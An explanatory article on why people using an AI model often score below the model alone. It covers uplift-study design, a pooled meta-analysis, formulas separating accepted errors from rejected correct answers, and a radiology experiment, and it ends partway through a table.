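# How misplaced trust in AI output makes people with a model do worse than the model alone

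## What assisted underperformance is, and how trust in AI output contributes to it

Assisted underperformance occurs when a person using an AI model scores lower on a task than the same model does alone. The term covers any kind of AI, from programs that flag suspicious X-rays to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person may do much better with the model than without it and still score lower than the model alone.

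To detect assisted underperformance, researchers need three scores for the same task. The *unassisted score* is what a person achieves without the model, usually with ordinary web search. The *model-alone score* is what the model achieves without a person. The *assisted score* is what a person achieves when allowed to use the model. *Uplift* is the assisted score compared with the unassisted score. Assisted underperformance means that the assisted score is lower than the model-alone score.

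*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone were right 55% of the time, slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its prediction before answering were right 69% of the time. Access to the AI thus raised human accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was still 4 points more accurate than people using it.

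### Uplift studies and the use of all three scores

An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who do not. In most of these studies, researchers assign people to groups at random so that they can attribute a difference in scores to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, commissioned one such study from RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants worked on hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without.

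Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift study" a misnomer because such studies don't always find uplift. They interviewed 16 researchers who run these studies and discussed 16 trials with them, seven of which tested whether a language model could help an attacker in a worst case.

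People who assess misuse risk for AI developers, governments and research institutes want to know how much harm a model would let people do that they could not do already. The unassisted score matters because a determined person can find a great deal with a search engine. Without that score, an assessor might attribute to the model knowledge that has been on the web for years. The assisted score shows what people currently get out of the model.

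The model-alone score is the easiest of the three to measure, since it needs no volunteers and assessors can repeat the test for every new release. An uplift study needs a new group of participants for each new model, as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues. Assessors therefore rely on tests of the model alone, and have to know how far the results differ from what people achieve with the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these tests may err in either direction. A test that asks the model each question once may understate the risk, because a real user can spend hours refining a plan with several models. It may also overstate the risk, if users fail to get the model to do what it can. In their trial, people with little biology training used models to work on biosecurity questions, and the models alone often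 did better than the people using them.

The gap between the assisted and model-alone scores also bears on what might happen after a release. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would do if they became much better at using it some years after a model's launch. An assisted score measured today captures only current performance. The model-alone score gives a rough idea of what users could reach by learning when to follow the model, though people working with a model can do better than the model alone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong also had people identify birds in photographs, with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

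### Two errors of trust, and other causes of a shortfall

A person who consults a model has to decide whether to accept each answer, and can err in two ways. *Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays, gets a confident yes with opening hours, and arrives to find it closed. *Underreliance* is rejecting or discounting output that is right. For example, a quiz player asks for the capital of Australia, reads "Canberra", and writes down Sydney because she has always thought it was Sydney.

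Some studies use these terms differently. Vaccaro and colleagues describe overreliance as treating the AI's suggestions as strong guidelines without looking for more information, and underreliance as ignoring them out of a dislike of automation. These are habits, and they don't always lead to errors. Someone who accepts a model's output without checking it will still be right whenever the model is. Errors defined by their outcome are easier to count, since the researcher needs to know only whether the output was right and whether the person accepted it.

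Automation bias and confirmation bias both contribute to these errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias leads to overreliance, while confirmation bias can lead to either error, depending on whether the model agrees with the person. The quiz player rejects "Canberra" because she already believes the answer is "Sydney", and she would have accepted "Sydney" for the same reason. How much harm each error does depends on how often the model is right, and general advice to be more sceptical, or more trusting, tends to reduce one error while increasing the other.

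Misjudged trust is only one reason why people fall short of the model, and final scores alone cannot separate it from the rest:

- Users may ask poor questions: one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, and might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about it.
- The model may refuse to help, and refusals can change without notice; another interviewee saw many more of them from what was nominally the same model, after an update.
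- The task may call for physical skill, so that a person who has read correct instructions for a laboratory procedure still botches it.
- Researchers may prompt the model differently when they test it alone, in which case the two scores come from two different tests.

The trial by Zhang and colleagues had several such differences between the people's and the models' tests. On one long virology task, the researchers gave the participants a published paper central to the problem but did not give it to the models. They also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the participants' version, and they scored a model's refusal as zero when they tested it alone. The paper and the zeros would make the people look better relative to the models, while the missing instructions would make them look worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices trusted the models too little, and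 they write that poor reliance strategies "may partly explain" why the people trailed the models on many of the tests.

### What the pooled experiments found

The broadest evidence on assisted underperformance is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, started from 5,126 papers, and kept only those that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Uplift studies often don't report all three.

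Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result into a common unit, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for studies with few participants. If test marks typically fall about 10 points either side of the average, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. Zero means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 95% interval beside an estimate gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the range includes zero, it is unclear whether there was a gain or a loss.

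People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average assisted person above roughly 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two parties, whichever that was in a given experiment, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The pooled figures vary a good deal between kinds of experiment:

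| Experiments | Number of results | Assisted score against the better of human and AI (95% interval) | Assisted against unassisted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |
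| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | 0.64 |
| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | 0.60 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | 0.58 |
| Published 2023 | 65 | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.81 |

The second row bears most directly on assisted underperformance because it covers tasks where the AI was stronger, so it compares the combination with the model alone. The loss there was more than twice the overall loss. Where people were stronger, the combination beat both. Comparing assisted scores with the AI's own across all 370 results gives a g of 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so these experiments don't show that people make a model's results worse in general, only on tasks where the model is better than they are.

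Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the pattern to trust. They suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are probably also worse at telling when to follow it, and in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The hotel reviews and bird photographs fit this account, since the participants came from the same pool and the AI was equally accurate on both tasks. The account remains a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis compares final scores and doesn't count how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Its data therefore can't show which of the two errors lowered the scores. The meta-analysis also found that showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its output, made no significant difference on average.

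Decision tasks, in which people choose among set options or give a number, showed a clear loss. Creation tasks, in which they write or draw something, showed a gain that was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but it calls for caution because only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks.

The average of −0.23 is also a limited guide to any particular case, because almost all of the variation between results (97.7%) reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. The comparison is strict too, because it always uses the better of two measured scores, which will sometimes be high by luck. Other researchers have since reanalysed the same data.

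The loss is also smaller in more recent studies. Recchia and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023, and the table's estimates for both years are close to zero, with wide intervals. Vaccaro and colleagues saw potential signs of progress in this, perhaps because researchers had begun to design experiments with the human-AI combination in mind. The mix of tasks and systems also differs from year to year, which could produce the same trend.

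Most of this work predates current chatbots. The search closed in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the systems were older kinds of prediction models. For 65 of the results, the researchers simulated the AI's output instead of using a working system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find, screen and code the studies with little human involvement, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that loss to −0.20.

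The return of the loss is evidence that the flat results of 2022 and 2023 were not the start of a steady improvement. But the newer estimate has weaknesses. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so the evidence lags behind the newest models because publication takes time. And the figure of −0.35 comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the other 397 did not measure how well the AI did alone.

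## How accepted errors and rejected correct answers add up

Since final scores can't separate overreliance from underreliance, it helps to sort the questions by whether the model was right. Three quantities are then enough:

- *p* is the chance that the model is right, which is the same as the model-alone score.
- *A* is the chance that the user ends up right when the model is right.
- *C* is the chance that the user ends up right when the model is wrong.

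The assisted score adds up the user's right answers from both kinds of question:

assisted score = *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*

Subtracting this from the model-alone score gives the shortfall:

shortfall = *p*(1 − *A*) − (1 − *p*)*C*

The term *p*(1 − *A*) is the share of questions that the model got right and the user got wrong, and (1 − *p*)*C* is the share that the model got wrong and the user corrected. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, a user who loses 10 of those right answers and corrects 4 of the 20 wrong ones scores 74, which is 6 fewer than the model alone. She would have beaten the model if she had corrected more than 10.

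### Why copying a model cannot lower the score below the model's

A user who copies every answer has an *A* of 1 and a *C* of 0, so her score is *p*. She repeats all the model's mistakes but adds none of her own. Accepting errors therefore can't by itself put a user below the model when both answer the same question and the model gives one answer. She scores lower only if she turns some of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

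Overreliance still hurts performance. In the example above, the user's four corrections made up for some of the ten answers she lost. If she had accepted all 20 errors, her shortfall would have been 10 instead of 6. Overreliance can also make people do worse than they would alone. A pharmacist who answers 90% of questions about drug interactions correctly on her own loses 10 percentage points if she copies a model that gets 80% right.

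This explains an apparent contradiction that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found in earlier studies. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet several research groups that studied such cases reported that most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong recommendations. Both can be true, because the groups measured the loss against a perfect score, so every accepted error counted as a loss. An accepted error loses nothing relative to the model's score, since the model got that question wrong too.

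### A worked example, and what happens when the model improves

In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. Asked directly, the model had got exactly three of each person's four questions right, so *p* is 0.75 and the model was wrong in 192 cases. People gave the right answer in 72 of those cases, so *C* is 72/192, or 0.375. Their overall score was 0.71, and solving the formula for *A* gives about 0.82. Recchia and colleagues don't report *A* or *C*, which are calculated here from their figures.

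Of 768 answers, people got about 103 wrong that the model had right, and 72 right that it had wrong. This net loss of about 31 answers put their score 0.04 below the model's. The 95% interval for the assisted score runs from 0.68 to 0.74, so the shortfall could plausibly be between 0.01 and 0.07.

A *C* of 0.375 probably overstates how often people caught the model's errors. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that the model had argued for the right answer in 20 of them, even though it had answered wrongly when tested. Not counting those 20 lowers *C* to 52 in 192, or 0.27. Some of the model's right answers may also have turned wrong in conversation, in which case *A* understates how willing people were to accept a right answer. The researchers did not analyse those conversations.

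If the model improves to 95% accuracy while *A* and *C* stay the same, the assisted score rises from 0.71 to 0.80, but the shortfall against the model grows from 0.04 to about 0.15. With a model this accurate, there are many more correct answers for people to reject and few wrong ones to correct.

The point at which users match the model follows from setting the shortfall to zero:

*C* / (1 − *A*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

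Users match the model's accuracy when the rate at which they correct its wrong answers, divided by the rate at which they spoil its right ones, equals the odds that the model is right. When the model is right 75% of the time, users have to correct its wrong answers at three times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. When it is right 95% of the time, they have to correct them at 19 times that rate. The people in the experiment corrected wrong answers at about 2.1 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones, which would have been enough to match a model that was right 68% of the time.

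*A* and *C* are unlikely to stay the same as models improve. People may accept more answers from a model with a better record, which would raise *A*. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, which would lower *C*. With a model that is 95% accurate, raising *A* by 0.10 adds 9.5 percentage points to the assisted score, while raising *C* by 0.10 adds only 0.5.

### Several answers, and tasks with many steps

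The formula assumes that the model gives one answer to one question. People often ask a chatbot the same thing several times, or get a list of possibilities. They can then succeed only if one of the outputs is right and they choose it:

assisted score = chance that at least one output is right × chance of picking a right one when there is one

If a model is right 60% of the time and a user collects three independent answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If she picks a right answer in half of those cases, she scores 47%, 13 points below the model's score on a single attempt. This calculation leaves out users who find the answer without the model.

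If the user had picked at random, she would have scored 60%, the same as the model. To score lower, she must favour wrong answers, perhaps because they sound more confident or match what she already thinks. Accepting an error can lower her score below the model's here because she also passes over a right answer. When there is only one answer, accepting an error can't do this. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its answers are unlikely to be independent, and asking three times then raises the chance of seeing a right answer by less than this example suggests.

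In a task of many steps, small losses multiply. If each step depends on the others and one undetected error ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is the chance of getting a single step right, multiplied by itself once for each step:

assisted score = [*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*]ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of steps, and *p*, *A* and *C* refer to a single step. The formula assumes that errors in different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step task correctly 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and so does a user who copies every step. A user who fixes half of the errors and leaves the right steps alone succeeds 78% of the time. But a user who fixes 30% of the errors and makes 3% of the right steps wrong succeeds only 52% of the time. She is less than 1.5 percentage points worse than the model on each step, but 8 points worse over ten steps.

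A model working alone may also discover a mistake later, for instance when a program it wrote fails to run. If it repairs half of its errors this way, it scores 78% on the ten-step task. A person who copies each step but never tells the model that something failed still scores 60%. Copying does as well as the model alone only if the user copies the answers the model would have ended up with by itself.

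### Telling right from wrong, and the tendency to accept

Someone with a high *A* may be good at recognising right answers, or may accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, developed to study how well people pick out a signal from background noise, separates these two possibilities. A radar operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one, but she'll raise many false alarms. To judge her skill, one needs to know both how often she reports real aircraft and how often she reports aircraft that aren't there.

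Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to cases where a person and an AI disagree. Accepting right advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. From the two rates they calculate discrimination, written *d′*, and the general tendency to accept or reject, written *c*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

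The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means a person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. A positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting advice, whatever its quality, and a negative *c* means they lean towards accepting it.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and judging news headlines. Most of the AI systems were classifiers built for one task, and only one was a chatbot (ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5). On average, the AI was right 77% of the time. It correctly contradicted people in 21% of all cases, but they adopted its answer in only 34% of those. It incorrectly contradicted them in another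 13% of all cases, and they kept their own correct answer in 80% of those.

The scores below estimate how well people would do if they responded differently to the AI. They are calculated from the pooled figures, assuming, as Berger and colleagues do, that people never change an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Response when the AI disagrees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* | Assisted score |
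|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | – | 69% |
| As in the pooled data | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 74% |
| Same discrimination, more willing to accept | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 | 77% |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | – | 77% |
| Better discrimination, no leaning either way | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 | 82% |
| Accept only right advice | 100% | 0% | – | – | 90% |

People in the pooled data scored about 3.5 points lower than the AI. They could have closed that gap by accepting more advice, without getting any better at judging it. To do much better than the AI, they would have needed to be better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Results varied widely between the datasets, and in some of them people with AI did better than the AI alone. For four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people accepted advice by comparing a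 group that had the AI with a group that did not.

How much of an AI's advice people should accept depends on whether they or the AI are more accurate. In one dataset, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that accepting more advice would have helped a lot. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, and were slightly more accurate (88%) than the AI (84%). Accepting more advice would not have helped there, and people would have improved only by getting much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

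A higher score is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at judging a model's output. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment published in 2026, adding written explanations to AI advice raised the measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations increased people's likelihood of following right and wrong advice by similar amounts, and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the difference.

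Being more willing to accept AI advice can also do harm. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to decide whether to approve loans, with AI advice that was right two thirds of the time. When the advice came with the predicted profit or loss from each choice, people followed it more often, especially when it was wrong. This was a small pilot study, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

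Jakubik and colleagues also show that people who accept an AI's answers at the same overall rate can differ widely in accuracy. If an AI is right on two thirds of the questions and people follow it on two thirds, they could score 100% by overriding it only when it's wrong, or 33% by overriding it only when it's right.

Guo and colleagues divide lost performance in a similar way. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. *Reliance loss* is what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. *Discrimination loss* is what they lose by following it on the wrong questions. (Guo and colleagues define overreliance as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so an occasional accepted error doesn't count as overreliance.)

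Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. They followed it somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss was discrimination loss. In their reanalysis of the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that even the ideal decision-maker would barely have beaten the AI, so people had almost nothing to gain by trying to pick out its mistakes and would have done better to follow it every time.

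### Measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure that many researchers now use. People answer each question once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

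Suppose a student starts with a wrong answer on 20 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 8 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 40%. If she starts with the right answer on 10 questions that the AI gets wrong, and keeps it on 7, her relative self-reliance is 70%. Someone who accepts every AI answer scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. The pooled figures from Berger and colleagues, 34% and 80%, are the same kind of measure.

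Simpler measures capture only how much AI influences people. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the *weight of advice* is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how people rely on AI, and that it is harder to judge whether the reliance was appropriate.

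*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten measured relative AI reliance and nine measured relative self-reliance. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate, but only eight reported an underreliance rate. Researchers who count only accepted errors miss the rejected correct answers that make people do worse than the model.

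The measure that Schemmer and colleagues proposed leaves out every question on which the person and the AI initially agreed, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, researchers can't infer reliance from those cases. It also requires the person's first answer, which people rarely write down before they ask a chatbot. *A* and *C* require only the model's answer and the user's final one, so researchers can calculate them for an ordinary uplift study if they keep the conversations. But *A* and *C* don't separate people's use of advice from what they already knew. A user who ignores the model, but on her own correctly answers 82% of the questions it gets right, has the same *A* as the people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

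## Discounting correct output: radiologists and a more accurate model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The AI gave probabilities, so the radiologists had to decide how far to move their own estimates towards the AI's, rather than simply accept or reject its output. This meant they could underrely on it to different degrees.

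### The experiment

The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It estimates the probability of each of a set of abnormalities from the image alone. Agarwal and colleagues took 324 past patient records from Stanford University's health system, each with a chest X-ray and a clinical history made up of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can help explain an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy area in the lung is often pus from pneumonia, but the chance that it is blood from a cancer is higher if the patient has no cough.

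The 227 radiologists read X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, and with both. This two-by-two design measures the effects of the AI and the history separately, and shows whether one changes the effect of the other. For each abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

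The researchers ran the experiment in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each setting, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four settings, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients again with it.

Showing each patient only once rules out memory effects, but researchers then can't measure how a radiologist's view of a patient changes when she sees the AI's prediction. The repeated readings at VinMec make this possible, but a radiologist might remember a prediction from an earlier session. The researchers found no sign of this, since later judgements did not shift towards earlier predictions. Showing the AI's prediction last removes the risk, but then a second look at the X-ray might change the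 judgement even without the AI.

The radiologists outside VinMec came from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools for radiology before. At the start, everyone saw the AI's published accuracy figures and 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect of having something. The researchers therefore scored the readings against the judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. Each specialist used the X-ray and the history to estimate the probability of every abnormality in all 324 patients. An abnormality counted as present if the five probabilities averaged more than 50%. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with that panel.

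### What seeing the AI's predictions changed

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability of abnormality to a random X-ray with an abnormality than to a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistically optimal combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's judgement would score 0.88, better than 86% of them. Most of the radiologists would have agreed with the panel more closely if they had copied the AI.

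Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's. To see whether this helped, the researchers measured the gap between each stated probability and the panel's verdict. A radiologist who says 30% when the panel found nothing is 30 points off. Without the AI or the clinical history, the average error was 22.6 points. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The clinical history lowered it by 0.9 points, or 4%, a statistically significant improvement. Adding the AI to the history made no further detectable difference to the error, and radiologists with the AI took about 4% longer.

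The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains on some X-rays cancelled out losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and reduced it for those who had been confident that there was no abnormality.

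Extra information should never make an ideal radiologist worse on average, because she can disregard a prediction that tells her nothing new. Radiologists who did worse with the AI must therefore have been combining its information with their own incorrectly.

### The weights radiologists gave to each source

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to study errors in judging probabilities. The equation uses odds, which are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

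log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the AI's evidence is. If the AI makes a particular prediction three times as often for patients with the abnormality as for patients without it, the ratio is 3. The weight *b* applies to the AI's evidence and *d* to the radiologist's own. An ideal radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that leaves out what she already learned from the X-ray. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias that it is larger.

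The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so much of their evidence overlaps. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence counts the shared part twice, a mistake Agarwal and colleagues call *signal dependence neglect*. To detect it, they trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from each radiologist's unassisted probabilities and the AI's predictions, and used it to estimate what an ideal reader would have concluded. They then tested which version of the equation best matched 11,420 pairs of judgements from the radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI.

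| Treatment of the overlap | *b* (weight on the AI) | *d* (weight on own judgement) | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Taken into account for the abnormality in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Taken into account across all abnormalities | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version that ignores the overlap fits far better than the other two, which statistical tests reject. In that version, radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own and treated its prediction as if it came from a different image.

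Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an opacity at 30%, so her odds are 3 to 7. The AI shows a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 3. With the estimated weights, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.26 × log(3) + 0.88 × log(3/7), or about 0.29 − 0.75 = −0.46. That gives odds of 0.63 and a probability of 39%.

Whether 39% is too low or too high depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the radiologist's. If the two had nothing in common, an ideal reader would multiply her odds by 3 and arrive at 56%, so the radiologist has moved too little. But if the AI's output was based only on the faint shadow that had already led her to 30%, an ideal reader would stay at 30%, and she has moved too far. So a person can give a model too little weight in general and still overreact to it in a particular case.

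### Why discounting alone does no harm and double counting can

The example also shows when a change of mind leads to a worse decision. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed abnormality, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of an abnormality is above one third. She would therefore recommend follow-up at 39% but not at 30%.

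Suppose that she discounts the AI but allows correctly for the overlap and gives her own evidence its full weight (*d* = 1). Her probability then moves in the same direction as an ideal reader's, but less far, so it always ends up between her old probability and the ideal one. If it crosses the one-third line, the ideal one does too, so an ideal reader would also make any change she makes to her decision because of the AI. At worst, her probability moves too little to change her decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any relative weighting of false alarms and misses. Automation neglect on its own can therefore explain why people with a model do worse than the model alone, but not why they do worse than they would without it.

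Ignoring the overlap removes this protection. In the example, if the AI's prediction adds no information beyond the shadow she has already seen, an ideal reader stays at 30% and does not recommend follow-up. The radiologist goes to 39% and recommends it, even though she gave the prediction only about a quarter of the weight that would be right if it were separate evidence. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, while an ideal reader would have lowered them.

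Agarwal and colleagues checked this by comparing the AI's evidence as it appears when the overlap is ignored with the same evidence after correcting for it:

- In 22.5% of readings, the two pointed in opposite directions. Seeing the AI raised the radiologists' error by 4.2 points.
- In 25.1%, they pointed the same way, and the uncorrected evidence was no stronger than the corrected evidence. Seeing the AI lowered the error by 9.5 points.
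- In the remaining 52.4%, they pointed the same way, but the uncorrected evidence was too strong. The error rose by 3.2 points.

The average is flat because a large gain in a quarter of the readings and smaller losses in the other three quarters nearly cancel out.

Fear of liability is another possible explanation. A radiologist who worries about being sued for a missed finding might raise her probability when the AI's is higher but refuse to lower it when the AI's is lower. The researchers tested the simplest version, where she reports whichever probability is larger. It fits worse, because radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that nothing was there, and those were the cases where the AI helped them.

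The proof that discounting is harmless holds exactly only when *d* is 1. The best-fitting estimate is 0.88, so radiologists also gave their own evidence slightly less weight when they had the AI's, which can cause some bad decisions. Automation bias can too, because a radiologist who gives the AI too much weight may overshoot the ideal probability and cross the decision threshold when she shouldn't.

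### Which X-rays to give to the radiologist, the AI or both

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, a hospital might do better to let either the AI or the radiologist decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best division of labour for airspace opacity by comparing three options at each level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI. They calculated the cost of each option as the harm from its errors plus the cost of any radiologist time, which they set at $10 a patient, roughly what they had paid. They counted the AI's prediction as free. Nobody knows what a missed opacity costs in dollars, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

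When a miss costs less than $100, the AI alone should decide almost every case, because the radiologist's time costs more than the errors she would prevent. When a miss is very costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases and the AI should decide the rest alone. In most of the cases that involve a radiologist, she should not see the AI's prediction, so radiologists should work with the AI on at most about a quarter of all cases.

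When the AI was confident that an opacity was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them worse. The division of cases between the AI and radiologists that leads to the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

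If radiologists combined the evidence correctly and a miss cost $10,000, 79% of cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. Even at that cost, the AI alone would decide the other 21%, because an ideal reader would reach the same decision anyway. The low share of cases that go to assisted radiologists therefore reflects how people currently use the predictions.

The calculation treats one abnormality at a time, but an X-ray may show several, and a radiologist checking for one would see the others. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases. The researchers leave both problems to later work.

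### How much depends on the panel and the model

A panel can be wrong, and some of the results depend on whose opinion is used as the standard. Agarwal and colleagues rescored the readings against several other standards, including the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment. The effects below are changes in average error, in points, so a negative number is an improvement. Their standard errors, a measure of statistical uncertainty, are 0.3 or 0.4 points.

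| Standard | Radiologists the AI beat | Effect of the AI's predictions | Effect of the clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, abnormality present above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
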